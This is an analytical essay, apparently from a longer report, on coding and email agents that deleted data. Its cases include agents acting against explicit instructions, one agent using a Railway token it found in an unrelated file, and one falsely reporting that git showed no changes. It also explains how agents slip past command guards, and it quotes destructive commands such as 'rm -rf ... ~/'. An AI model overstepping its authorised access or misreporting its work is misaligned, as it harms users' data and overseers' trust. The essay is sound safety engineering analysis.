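Replit has since built roughly this. According to Replit's *Development and production databases*, every app now has two databases. The agent can create and modify tables in the development database, but it can only read the production database, through a read-only copy (a replica) that Replit keeps up to date. A mistaken deletion sent to the replica should fail however the agent words the command. This is Replit's own account, but the same page describes several ways users can check which database their app uses.

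The checks are useful because variable names are still misleading. REPLIT_ENVIRONMENT can be set to "production" in the agent's workspace while the workspace is connected to the development database, because the variable refers to Replit's own platform. The development and production environments both store the database address in DATABASE_URL, with a different value in each.

Publishing is the main way an agent's work in development can still damage production data. When a user publishes a new version, Replit applies the structural changes made in development, such as added or deleted columns, to the production database. Thom's *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit* describes this process as deterministic and based on an existing tool, drizzle-kit, rather than on a language model, but it can still delete data. Suppose the agent renames the column "phone"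 to "mobile" in development. The structures alone don't show whether the column was renamed or was deleted and replaced with an empty one, so Replit asks the user whether it was a rename. If the user doesn't confirm, the phone numbers are deleted from the production database.

Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user try the app on a migrated copy of production, and applies the changes only after approval. These precautions are sensible, but they mean that the fifth assumption in the list above now depends on a person understanding a warning. In another forum thread, *I need a manual refresh/clear from Replit engineer*, a user reports that publishing proposed to drop a column from each of three tables, although all three columns existed and worked in development. The user suspected that Replit was comparing against an outdated record of the database, and was still waiting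 for support on the ninth day. This is a single complaint with no reply from Replit, but if the user is right, publishing can propose deletions that neither the agent nor the user made.

Users can also copy the development data into the production database. Replit warns that this overwrites any existing production data, so if an agent has damaged the development database, copying it would replace the production data with the damaged version.

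Separation also covers only databases that Replit manages. Some users connect their app to an outside database by saving its address in the project's secrets. That database doesn't appear in Replit's database panel, and the restriction on the agent wasn't designed to cover it. Code that the agent runs in the workspace could presumably use the saved address to change live data.

On Replit's older system, copying an app (a "fork") also copied the address of its database, so both apps and their published versions wrote to the same database. Replit did not shut these shared databases down until 8 June 2026, more than ten months after Masad announced the separation. Until then, a fork's owner could lose data to an agent working on somebody else's copy of the app. A guard that detected sharing by comparing database addresses would have to check which system it was running on. Two projects with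 the same address shared a database on the older system, but on the current one the built-in development address is the same inside every project, even though each project has its own database.

### "Only ADD new code"

Some instructions are harder to enforce with a technical safeguard than a code freeze. In Al Hasan and Biswas's web deployment case, a developer told the agent to add new code without modifying any existing code, but the agent changed wrangler.toml, which holds the settings for programs running on the servers of the internet company Cloudflare. The developer reported this on 30 September 2025 as issue 8549 in Claude Code's public tracker.

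A guard could treat the order as a ban on writing to any file that already exists. That would have protected wrangler.toml, but it would also block most useful patches, because new code does nothing until some existing file refers to it. The guard could instead let the agent insert lines into existing files but not alter or remove any, which git can check by comparing versions. The agent could then still insert a setting that changes how the whole system starts. This looser guard would have prevented the failed start only if the agent altered a line of wrangler.toml rather than inserting one, and the excerpt in Al Hasan and Biswas doesn't show which it did. The developer probably didn't need to choose between the two readings until the agent violated one or both.

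A guard could have handled another part of the complaint more easily. The agent told the developer that git showed no changes when there were some, and it pushed code without waiting for the developer to verify it. If the scaffold had checked git for changes itself before every push and shown the developer the result, the agent's false statement would have done little harm.

### An inbox and a lost instruction

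In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected OpenClaw to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. It began deleting messages anyway. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini hosting it to kill the process.

According to Yue, quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which replaces older conversation with a summary, and her instruction was lost in the process. She was less certain of the cause than most headlines suggested. Before the accident, she had deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's settings files, but she acknowledged that she might have missed one. She said she hadn't figured that part out yet.

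The size of the loss is also uncertain. Windows Central reports hundreds of deleted emails. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes the researcher Kate Crawford describing the loss as the entire inbox. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent attempted to delete emails. All three accounts appear to rely on Yue's posts and screenshots, and no session log is public. There is good evidence that an OpenClaw agent acted on her mail against her instruction. The claim that compaction was the cause is a plausible inference by someone who knows the field.

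OpenClaw's documentation makes it more plausible, though the documentation may describe a later version than the one Yue ran. OpenClaw's *Compaction* explains that when a history is too long for the summarising model, the scaffold cuts each of the user's older messages to 2,000 characters and leaves some out if they don't all fit. OpenClaw now carries a copy of the user's active request through repeated compactions, which is the obvious fix for a case like Yue's. But when the summary fails its quality checks, the scaffold may store it anyway. The documentation calls this fallback "deliberately lossy" and warns that older details and pending requests may drop out of the model's context.

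The full conversation stays on disk after compaction. Yue's instruction was probably still on the Mac mini when the deletions began, in a file that was no longer sent to the model and that no safeguard checked. A setting in the scaffold that required a click before each deletion would have stayed in force however many times the conversation was compacted. OpenClaw has such a setting, at least for shell commands, but in ordinary single-user installations it is off by default, which the project describes as intentional. It is unknown whether Yue had changed the setting, or whether the deletions went through the shell at all.

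She had tested the arrangement for weeks on a small "toy" inbox, where it worked. That inbox was presumably too small to trigger compaction, so even a longer test would not have revealed this failure.

Afterwards the agent apologised and told her that it had saved her requirement to memory "as a hard rule". If that memory is one of the text files that the model reads, as OpenClaw's documentation suggests, the new rule still depends on the model to follow it, as the old one did.

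### Whether better models will simply obey

One could argue that this problem is temporary. The Replit and Claude Code accidents involved models from 2025, and later models may well follow instructions more reliably. In Shashank's test of the returns desk, three newer models attempted nothing in 18 runs that the guard had to block. If models soon obey a freeze as reliably as a database server enforces its permissions, it hardly matters whether the freeze depends on the model or the server.

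This is a serious argument for rules like Lemkin's freeze, and its strength depends on how often the model breaks them. Suppose a model respects a freeze in 99.99% of the steps where it could break it, and that the steps are independent. Over 10,000 such steps, the chance of at least one violation is about 63%. A single turn can run to hundreds of steps, so one busy user might reach that number in a few weeks. That risk may be acceptable for a draft document, but not for the only copy of a customer database. A much better model would break the freeze less often, but its failure rate would still be an estimate.

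A model also can't obey an instruction that is missing from its prompt. If Yue is right about compaction, her order was no longer in her agent's prompt, so the agent didn't decide to ignore it. Scaffold faults can remove other information that a model relies on. Anthropic describes a bug in its own software that kept discarding Claude's earlier reasoning from the prompt, and Claude went on executing tasks "increasingly without memory of why" it had chosen them. The bug didn't delete users' instructions, but making a model more obedient wouldn't protect against one that did.

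The shared database is the hardest case for the objection. If a user had told a perfectly obedient model to change the development database as it liked and never to touch production, the model could have followed both orders as it understood them and still deleted the live records on Replit in July 2025. A more careful model might have helped by checking where the connection led before running anything destructive. Better models will probably do this more often, which would prevent some accidents that no one has thought to write a rule against. But the check can find only what the environment reveals, and a "Development Database" heading above live customer data would mislead a careful model too.

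No guard can enforce instructions such as "don't break anything that works" or "delete only what I won't need", because they have no definition that a program could check. The user has to rely on the model's judgement to follow them. A guard can still make mistakes easier to undo, for example by letting the agent move messages to a trash folder but not empty it.

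## Credentials and infrastructure access wider than the task

Replit had given its agent the database connection that the agent misused. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted another company's live database using a credential it had found in a file. Nobody had given it that credential for the job.

The company, PocketOS, makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and customer records. It hosted its database on Railway, a cloud provider. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published a long account the day after the deletion, and Railway soon published its own.

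### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane writes that Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment when it came across a credential mismatch (roughly, a service rejected the password or token a program presented). The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a virtual disk on which a database stores its files, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

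To do that, it needed a token for Railway's API, and it searched until it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains for the company's services. The agent used it in a curl command that called Railway's volumeDelete operation. Railway accepted the token and immediately deleted the volume, which held the live database. Crane said the deletion took nine seconds. Railway's backups of the volume disappeared too, and the newest backup Crane could still restore was three months old.

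Railway and its customer had reason to blame each other, but their accounts match on the main points. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which Abdelwahab wrote for Railway, reproduces the same command and confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine and that the volume belonged to production. Crane later went through the Cursor session log on video, according to ServiceNow's *Did you know Jer from PocketOS came to K26?*. This is much better evidence than there is for the Replit deletion.

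It is less clear why the agent chose that volume. When Crane asked, the agent answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume's ID. This answer, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of the cause, as are other agents' confessions.

### The date, the outage and the missing three months

Most of the apparent disagreement among published reports about when this happened and how bad it was can be resolved by reading them closely. The deletion took place on Friday 24 April, because Crane wrote about "yesterday afternoon" in a post that Tom's Hardware (2026) shows was dated Saturday 25 April. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page also gives 24 April. The OECD monitor's entry is dated 27 April, by which time the story had spread.

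The OECD monitor and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* both report a 30-hour outage, but Crane's thirty hours were the time since the deletion, during which Railway could not tell him whether it could recover the data. By the end of his post, he had restored the three-month-old backup, and his customers were working again with large gaps in their records. He doesn't say how long the service was completely down.

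Because of the gaps in the data, the rental firms had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars on Saturday morning. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were still in the billing system but no longer in the database.

TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* describes a restoration from the three-month-old backup, which was correct when Crane wrote his post, but on 27 April he announced that Railway's chief executive had told him the data was recovered. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently full, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data. The lasting harm was probably a weekend of disrupted rentals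 and the work of merging the recovered records with any entered since.

### Four assumptions and what a proof would have needed

PocketOS relied on four assumptions about its tools and accounts, and all four were false. Written as conditions that somebody could check, they are:

- B₁: every volume that the agent's session can change belongs to staging alone.
- B₂: Railway accepts each token within the session's reach only for the work that the token is meant for, and that work never includes deleting a live volume.
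- B₃: Railway deletes a live volume only after a person has approved that deletion through a channel the agent cannot operate.
- B₄: nothing the session can send to Railway removes both the live data and the last usable copy of it.

Let φ be the rule that an agent's session never deletes a live volume without a person's approval. Write ∨ for "or", and let A stand for the remaining assumptions, such as that Railway's servers apply their own permissions correctly. Then

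M ⊨ (A ∧ (B₁ ∨ B₂ ∨ B₃) ⇒ φ).

Any one of the first three conditions would have been enough to guarantee φ. B₄ guarantees only that PocketOS can get its data back, because the agent could still delete the volume. This guarantee is weaker than φ but still very valuable.

The formula would hold for any scaffold M, even a plain loop with no guard, because if Railway refuses the request, it doesn't matter what Cursor lets through. The conclusion therefore follows from the assumptions alone, and only PocketOS and Railway could have made those assumptions true.

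**The task stayed in staging.** The agent was assigned a task in staging, but nothing confined its session to that environment. The credentials a session can read, including forgotten ones, determine what it can change. PocketOS was best placed to make B₁ true. Railway offers tokens limited to one project and one environment, so PocketOS could have given the agent a staging token and kept every other token off the agent's machine.

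It would also have had to check that no volume served both staging and production. A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, assumed that the deleted volume did. The agent's explanation also hints at this, but neither Crane nor Abdelwahab confirms it. If so, PocketOS had much the same problem as Replit had with its shared database, and a token limited to staging might not have protected the live data.

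**The false assumption was that the token gave only the access its task required.** Crane writes that Railway's tokens had no limits by operation, environment or resource, and that every token was "effectively root", meaning it could do anything. Abdelwahab disagrees. Railway had separate tokens for a whole account, one workspace or one project, and it also had a login system, OAuth, with finer permissions for outside applications. Crane's token was the broadest kind. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required.

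Abdelwahab also claims that "the right scope existed", which is doubtful. The account, workspace and project tokens differ in where they work, but Abdelwahab mentions no difference in what they can do there. Custom domains mostly matter for the live service, so a token for managing them would presumably need access to production. So even the narrowest project token that could do Crane's job might have been able to delete the production volume. PocketOS needed a token that could change domains and nothing else. Only Railway could have established B₂, because its servers decide what each token permits. Crane could at most have discovered that B₂ was false, by testing the token on a volume he didn't need.

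**Deletion required confirmation** only in Railway's dashboard, the website where a person can perform the same operations as through the API. Volumes deleted in the dashboard also stayed recoverable for 48 hours, while the API deleted them immediately. An earlier engineering post by Abdelwahab shows that the delayed deletion starts as one of the steps in committing a batch of changes to an environment. The safeguard was part of that route rather than a property of the volume, so requests through other routes bypassed it. This is a failure of complete mediation inside the cloud provider. Even a correct proof that the dashboard never destroys a volume without notice would not have helped PocketOS, because its volume was deleted through the API.

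Crane wanted Railway to require someone to type the volume's name. Several Hacker News commenters replied that an agent would type it. One described a better design from his own work. A dangerous request first returns a one-time code and a list of everything it would delete, and nothing happens until the caller sends the code back. A careful model might notice a production database in the list and stop. But the model can also send the code, so this design makes accidents less likely but doesn't establish B₃.

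For B₃, the approval has to come through something the agent can't operate, such as a message to a phone. Crane argued in the same discussion that all destructive actions should need a person's approval. Another commenter objected that companies then couldn't automate any deletion, and many rely on scripts that delete old test systems every night. B₃ avoids most of this problem because it covers only live volumes, but Railway then has to know which volumes are live, and a wrong label would defeat it. Only Railway could have built such a check. It instead extended the 48-hour delay to the API, which protects the data without requiring anyone's approval.

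**Backups were wrongly assumed to be safe if the original data was lost.** Railway's documentation had contradicted this before the accident, listing "Wiping a volume deletes all backups" among the caveats for its backup feature. At least one customer, tlonny, had noticed. In *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, tlonny described regularly wiping test volumes and worried about one day wiping production by mistake and losing the backups too. Another user replied that there seemed to be no way to prevent it.

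Crane concluded that Railway stores the backups on the same volume as the data. The warning doesn't quite establish that, and Abdelwahab says instead that the API call set off a cascading deletion in Railway's records, which made the backups "look unavailable". A proof that copies are independent depends less on where they are stored than on which commands can delete each one. If one request deletes both copies, they aren't independent, even on different continents. If no single request can do that, they might be independent even in the same building, at least against this kind of accident.

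Railway also kept offsite "disaster backups" for all customers, even those who hadn't set up backups. Abdelwahab doesn't say which copy the recovery used. PocketOS couldn't have relied on that copy in a proof, because for more than thirty hours Railway couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible.

PocketOS could have established B₄ without Railway's help by regularly exporting the database to another provider, under a password that wasn't stored on the agent's machine. Bookings made after the last export would still have been lost, but with daily exports the loss would have been at most one day of bookings instead of three months.

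That is still sound advice for Railway's customers. In the August 2026 version of its *Postgres* backup guide, Railway repeats that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups, and recommends exporting copies that users control entirely. The 48-hour delay may not cover wiping, which is a different operation from deleting. In May 2026, a user who had accidentally replaced a database volume asked for help in the forum thread *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026). The reply offered a restoration link if the user had deleted the old volume, but apparently no such remedy if the user had wiped it.

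### How a token in a file gets past the guard

A rule against deleting volumes could have prevented this only if Cursor's guard could detect that an action would delete a volume.

Suppose PocketOS had added a Railway tool with a delete function to the scaffold's declared tools, and the guard asked a person to approve every use of that function. An engineer could prove that the scaffold never runs the function without approval. The agent could still have destroyed the database exactly as it did without breaking the proved rule, because it would not have used that function.

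The agent would have needed only two ordinary steps. It would first search the project's files, as coding agents constantly do, and the results would put the token into its prompt. It would then propose a shell command containing the token. The guard would detect a call to the shell tool but none to the Railway tool. The guard could search the command for "volumeDelete", but the agent might instead write the request into a small program and run that. It could do so without intending to evade the guard, since agents routinely write and run small programs.

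Railway can't tell whether a request with a valid token came from the guarded tool, from curl or from Crane himself, because this type of token works for whoever presents it. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), which proposes a replacement for such tokens, calls them ambient bearer secrets and lists them as one of four recurring faults in a small set of documented incidents. Another is tokens that permit far more, and remain valid far longer, than the task requires.

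Complete mediation here would mean that every request Railway would accept on PocketOS's behalf passes through the guard. This requires that the session either can't read the token or can't reach Railway's servers except through the guarded tool. A list of forbidden commands can't ensure either condition. PocketOS could have kept the session from reading the token by moving the file that contained it, if anyone had remembered the token was there.

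Abdelwahab recommends Railway's new server for AI tools, which uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside services. Users log in through a browser and choose which projects the agent may access, and the tokens expire quickly and don't stay on disk. This is an improvement, but an agent connected to the new server can still find an old token in a file and send its request to the API directly. The agent at PocketOS bypassed Railway's safer routes this way. So Abdelwahab's conclusion that "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" doesn't follow from the fact that the server offers only predefined tools.

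Forgotten tokens are common. *Agent Authenticator* cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, of which 88% need a credential and 53% rely on fixed keys or personal tokens. It also cites a survey of public code on GitHub that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, 2,117 of them still valid. The survey includes only secrets that people published by mistake, and nobody has counted the tokens in private folders, where agents do most of their work.

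Model developers could also try to train the behaviour away. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) sets out a rubric for judging when an agent exceeds what its user authorised. In one constructed example, which the rubric rates as severe, the user's token has expired, and the agent finds and uses a colleague's token marked "do not share". PocketOS is a less obvious case, since the token belonged to the user's own company and Crane mentions no such mark on it. A model would have had to infer from the file that the token was only for domains, and then treat that purpose as a limit. A good model might well do this, but enforcement of the rule would still be delegated to the model.

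### Who was responsible

Crane blamed Cursor, Railway and the way the backups were set up. He had paid for the best model on the market and configured it with explicit safety rules, and Cursor promised in its documentation "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands from damaging production. Many readers on Hacker News criticized Crane, pointing out that he had left a powerful token in a file, had no recent backup outside Railway, and accepted none of the blame in a very long post. Some also thought Railway shared the fault for issuing such a token without a clear warning.

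The agent proposed a deletion that nobody had requested and used a token meant for something else. Both were bad choices, and an experienced engineer would have asked first. But the agent could not have created any of the four conditions, and another safeguard that depends on its good judgement could fail in the same way.

Cursor let the request through. Crane's complaint is fair if the documentation led him to expect a software check on destructive commands, although "can stop" is a weaker promise than "will stop". His evidence that the agent broke its instructions is less convincing than it looks. The rule that the agent quoted back to him begins "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands" and gives force-pushing as an example. The request went to a cloud provider and was not a git command, so enforcing that rule would not have stopped it. TechRepublic's summary drops the word "git",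 which makes the rule seem to cover the deletion. The agent also quoted an order never to guess, which no guard could check. Crane says PocketOS had its own project rules, which may have gone further.

Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery, so the editor's side of the story is missing.

PocketOS decided where to store the token and how many copies of its data to keep, so it could have established B₁ and B₄ by itself. Its share of the responsibility is therefore large, though Crane could hardly have guarded against a power he didn't know the token had. Only Railway could have established B₂ and B₃. It had already built a delay for deletions, but the delay didn't apply to those made through the API. Railway acknowledged this and changed it within days. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), which examines the case from an insurer's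 point of view, divides responsibility similarly, noting that instructions reportedly existed but that no technical barrier at the token or the backups enforced the limit on production.

The accident required omissions by both companies. The forgotten file would have been harmless if its token had been limited to domains. Even with the carelessly designed API, PocketOS would have lost only an afternoon if there had been an independent copy of the data. Other agents have also operated without such limits. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), a catalogue of 199 agent incidents that includes attacks, classifies 27 as "unchecked authority", meaning that a human process would have required a confirmation, a limit or narrower access for the same action.

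### DataTalks.Club and a record of the wrong system

Two months before the PocketOS accident, another founder lost a live database. Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, an online community that teaches data engineering. He had deliberately given Claude Code access to his Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud account, so no stray token was involved. He described the loss in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, under the name alexeyondata.

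The accident involved Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources to match a written description. Terraform records the resources it manages in a state file. The command "terraform plan" compares the description with the state file and lists the changes needed, "terraform apply" makes those changes, and "terraform destroy" removes every resource listed in the state file.

On the evening of 26 February 2026, Grigorev was moving the website of a new project, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he added it to the Terraform setup that already ran the DataTalks.Club course platform. Claude advised him to keep the two separate, but he overruled it. He had recently changed computers and left the Terraform state file on the old one. Without that file, Terraform treated the existing platform as if it didn't exist and began to build it again. Grigorev noticed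 the long list of new resources and cancelled, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.

Grigorev told Claude to find the duplicates with the AWS command-line tool and delete only those. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed the agent to it so it could compare the two sets. Claude unpacked the archive, and the old state file replaced the current one without Grigorev noticing. A little later, the agent reported that it couldn't finish the job with the AWS tool and would run "terraform destroy" instead, since Terraform had created the resources and could remove them more cleanly. This seemed logical to Grigorev, and he let it go ahead.

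The command deleted the database, network, servers and load balancers of the live course platform. Two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries were lost, along with the automatic snapshots. One table alone held 1,943,200 rows. AWS support found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see in his own console, and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. He had upgraded his support plan to get a quick answer, which added about 10% to his AWS bill.

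Fortune (2026) attributes the loss to a setup mistake on the new laptop that left the automation with wrong information about what was real. That explains the duplicates but not the deletion. While the old record was missing, Terraform had no record of the course platform, so "terraform destroy" couldn't have deleted it. The deletion became possible when the agent restored an accurate record of production.

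The condition that a proof would need is easy to state with sets. Let S be the resources listed in the state file, N the new duplicates and P the production resources. The command deletes S. Grigorev's order was to delete only things in N. Before the swap, S presumably contained the duplicates and nothing else, so the command would have done what he wanted. After the swap, S contained P. The text of the command was the same in both cases, so a guard that judged it by its text could not have told them apart. The guard would have needed to read the state file immediately before the command ran, and to check that

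S ∩ P = ∅,

which means that the two sets have nothing in common. It would also have had to stop anything from replacing the file between the check and the deletion.

Terraform can supply S but not P, because only Grigorev could have said which resources the live platform needed. It is easier to have AWS block deletions. Grigorev later switched on deletion protection for databases in both AWS and Terraform, but he notes that someone can still remove it with a command. A proof that relied on this protection would therefore also have to assume that the agent's credential cannot switch it off.

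Grigorev also moved the state file to shared storage in AWS, so that it no longer depends on one laptop. This prevents the duplicates but does not make "terraform destroy" safer, because a complete and accurate state file lets that command remove everything. Separating the two projects would have helped far more. If the new site had had its own AWS account and credential, AWS would have refused the agent's requests to delete the course platform, whatever state file the agent used. He was considering this separation for the new project when he wrote about the accident. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he argues that limiting access matters more than trying to block each dangerous command.

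His backups had the same flaw as those at PocketOS. He had expected the daily snapshots to survive, but the request that deleted the database also included an instruction to delete them. He now keeps copies that Terraform doesn't manage. Every night, an automatic job tests part of his original assumption by restoring the latest backup and running a query on it.

Grigorev called the accident his own fault. He knew that the agent could run Terraform on his live account, whereas the PocketOS token had powers that its owner didn't know about. Grigorev was wrong about what the command would remove at that moment, and the access he had granted made that mistake damaging.

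### The television series that an agent may not have deleted

In October 2026, news of a similar loss reached a much larger audience. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reported that an agent with access to a production server had erased the finished second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, the Swedish version of an American competition show. The evidence for the agent's role is poor.

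On 14 October, the newspaper Aftonbladet first reported, citing unnamed sources, that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to the server that held the edited episodes, and that the agent had deleted everything. According to the summary of that report in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026), the broadcaster TV4 confirmed a "technical breakdown" but knew nothing of any AI. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, at first told Aftonbladet that the cause was still unclear. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) reports that TV4 then investigated and blamed "the human factor" at the production company and "not AI". *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) treats that denial as the main news.

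Tom's Hardware includes TV4's finding, but only after telling the story as if the agent's role were settled. It notes that nobody has reported what the agent was doing on the server, and guesses that it was managing files. No report names the agent, the model or the command, and no one has published a log. TV4's denial isn't conclusive either, because the broadcaster has released no details and "the human factor" could include a person who gave a program too much access. Still, a named executive and an investigation are better evidence than anonymous sources with no technical details. The case should not count as an agent accident unless more evidence appears.

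The edit was lost. The premiere moved from 22 November to 2027, and the editors had to start again from the raw footage. Lindqvist said "the big problem" was that the production company's backup had not worked.

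## File commands that did something other than intended

What Grigorev's "terraform destroy" removed depended on a file that the command didn't mention. The effects of everyday commands for deleting and renaming files likewise depend on the shell that reads them, the folder they run in and the links on the disk. An agent or guard that checks only a command's text can therefore be badly wrong about what the command will do.

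### A tilde at the end of a line

On 8 December 2025 a Mac user reported on Reddit that Claude Code had been cleaning up packages in an old repository when it ran this command:

`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

Claude Code ran "rm -rf", which deletes folders and everything in them without asking, on three project folders and "~/", which is shorthand for the user's home folder. Willison (2025) quoted the command the next day. *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*, a repost of the user's own text, shows that the command comes from Claude's reading of the session log, so the evidence is good but second-hand. Docker, which sells sandboxes for coding agents, says the losses included years of project files and family photos, and the Mac's store of saved passwords, without which even Claude Code could no longer log in. `rm -rf ~` would have deleted the same folder,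 so the "trailing slash" that Docker blames made no difference.

The shell rewrites an `rm` command before `rm` starts. It replaces a tilde with the path of the home folder, a variable with its value and an asterisk with a list of file names, and `rm` receives only the result. According to a bug report of 28 November 2025 (issue 12637 in Claude Code's tracker), Claude Code mistakenly created a folder named "~" and later tried to remove it with `rm -rf ~`. The shell replaced the tilde with the path of the real home folder, so the command targeted that folder instead. Quotation marks around the tilde would have prevented the loss.

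The developer Mike Wolak filed an earlier report, issue 10077, on 21 October 2025. According to Docker, Claude Code ran "rm -rf" from the root, the folder that contains all the others, on a Linux system inside Windows. The log held thousands of "Permission denied" messages for system folders, and every file that Wolak owned was gone. He had not turned off permission prompts. Docker writes that the permission system failed to detect what the command would expand to before he approved it. If so, the text he approved didn't show what the command would delete, but Docker doesn't reproduce the command, so it is hard to judge what he could have noticed.

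Anthropic states that Claude Code now prompts the user before removing the root or home folder, even in the mode that skips other prompts, as a "circuit breaker against model error". According to Morph's *claude --dangerously-skip-permissions (2026)*, this guard also catches `rm -rf "$DIR"/*`, because that command becomes `rm -rf /*` when the variable is empty. The guard would have prompted the user before the Mac command ran, since the tilde appears in the command's text.

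A deletion guard covers only the removals it recognises. In August 2026 the developer Sebastien Guillemot lost 700 GB, including a week's work, while Claude was testing a script meant to make deletions safer. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes the loss to a variable collision, which normally means that two parts of a program used one name for different values. A guard can't detect such a collision by looking for "~" or "/".

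### A backslash that meant the whole drive

On 15 June 2026 a Windows user asked Cursor's agent to move a project folder from the Desktop to drive D:. The move worked. The agent then decided to delete the old folder, now empty, and attached the description "Force remove empty Desktop folder via cmd". With a shorter path, its command was:

`cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"C:\Temp\old\""`

The user's report, *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, reproduces the recorded command and its output, which leave little doubt about what happened. The output is about 95 kilobytes of "Access denied" messages for files all over the drive. Most of the installed software was gone, and the user had to reinstall Windows. The report puts the loss at about 200 GB, but that figure is doubtful because the report also describes free space falling from 400 GB to 200 GB, and deleting files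 should increase free space.

Two shells read that line in turn. PowerShell, the newer Windows shell, starts cmd, the older one, and cmd runs rmdir. The option /s removes a whole folder tree and /q suppresses the request for confirmation. In many programming languages, \" inside quoted text stands for a quotation mark. PowerShell uses a backtick for that purpose, so it treats the backslash as an ordinary character and ends the quoted text at the next quotation mark. The part it hands to cmd then begins

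`rmdir /s /q \`

and a backslash on its own means the root of the current drive. Herter (2026), in *ChatGPT 5.3 Codex erases entire hard drive thanks to tiny error*, gives this explanation for a loss in February, when OpenAI's model was supposed to clear out some temporary Python folders.

The same form of command wiped another Cursor user's D: drive on 28 July. Aleksey_Nm (2026), in *[Windows] Agent Shell* counted about 210,201 file deletions in 40 seconds. One of the two users thinks that cmd strips the outer quotation marks, while the other blames a backslash at the end of the path, although the path in the recorded command doesn't end in one. Cursor's staff confirmed to both that this kind of nesting can send the deletion to the wrong place, but didn't explain step by step how that happens. Herter's explanation fits the outputs best, because both outputs list paths that start with a backslash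 and no drive letter.

A guard that reads this command sees the path of one small folder. Let G(s) be the target that the guard extracts from a command s, and X(s) the target that rmdir finally receives. A proof that the agent deletes only what the guard approved needs the assumption that

G(s) = X(s)

for every command it lets through. This is an assumption about tool semantics, and it was false here because the shell's quoting rules differed from the ones the agent had in mind. An engineer could make it true by having the guard imitate both shells exactly, which is laborious and breaks when either shell changes. It is easier to refuse the doubtful cases. Anthropic describes a check of this kind for PowerShell file commands in Claude Code. If an argument contains a quotation mark, so that its quoted and unquoted readings differ, Claude Code asks the user even when the path looks permitted.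 Another way is to hand the path straight to the operating system as a value, so that no shell parses it.

Cursor had a separate tool for deleting files, and its records show that the user approved a call to that tool one step before the accident. Cursor then ran the destructive shell command without asking because auto-run was on. Cursor's File-Deletion Protection would have added little, since its staff said it "mainly catches rm". After losing the D: drive, Aleksey_Nm wrote a guard that blocks deletion of a drive root or any folder containing the shell's current directory, and asks for confirmation before other deletions. The guard would have caught this command, but it detects deletions by looking for known words such as "rmdir", and if it crashes, Cursor runs the command anyway.

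### 883 pictures under one name

A Mac user asked Cursor's agent to rename several hundred pictures, giving each a new prefix but keeping its number, and to leave about 250 other files in the folder alone. No deletion command was involved, but *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)* reports that only one of about 883 pictures survived, a file of about 50 KB. The 250 other files were unharmed.

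The agent had written a loop to rename the pictures using the number in each old name. The loop read that number from BASH_REMATCH, a variable that the bash shell fills in after matching a pattern. Macs use a different shell, zsh, which by default stores the matched parts under other names, so BASH_REMATCH was empty and every picture got the same new name. The rename command, "mv", normally replaces any file that already has the new name, so each picture overwrote the one before it.

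When a bulk rename gives several files the same new name, each file overwrites the previous one and only the last remains. Here, the command gave all 883 pictures the same name, so 882 were lost. A bulk rename avoids this if it gives every file a different name that no existing file already has.

Injectivity isn't quite enough. If R is the set of names belonging to the other files in the folder, the new names must also avoid those:

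f(S) ∩ R = ∅.

The order of the renames matters too. Suppose a script renames 1.jpg to 2.jpg and 2.jpg to 3.jpg. No two files get the same new name, but if the script starts with 1.jpg, it overwrites the old 2.jpg before that file has moved. Starting with the highest number avoids this, as does first moving every file to its new name in an empty folder. The file system must also treat the new names as different. Most Macs treat Bag.jpg and bag.jpg as the same name, so a checker that compares the letters exactly could approve a rename that loses a file.

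A program can check all this before anything moves if it has the list of old and new names. Cursor's staff suggested getting the list from a dry run, in which the loop prints each mv command instead of executing it. The list would have shown 883 identical targets, an error that a person or a three-line script could easily have caught. The dry run has to use the same shell as the real run, though, because in bash the agent's loop would presumably have printed 883 correct names.

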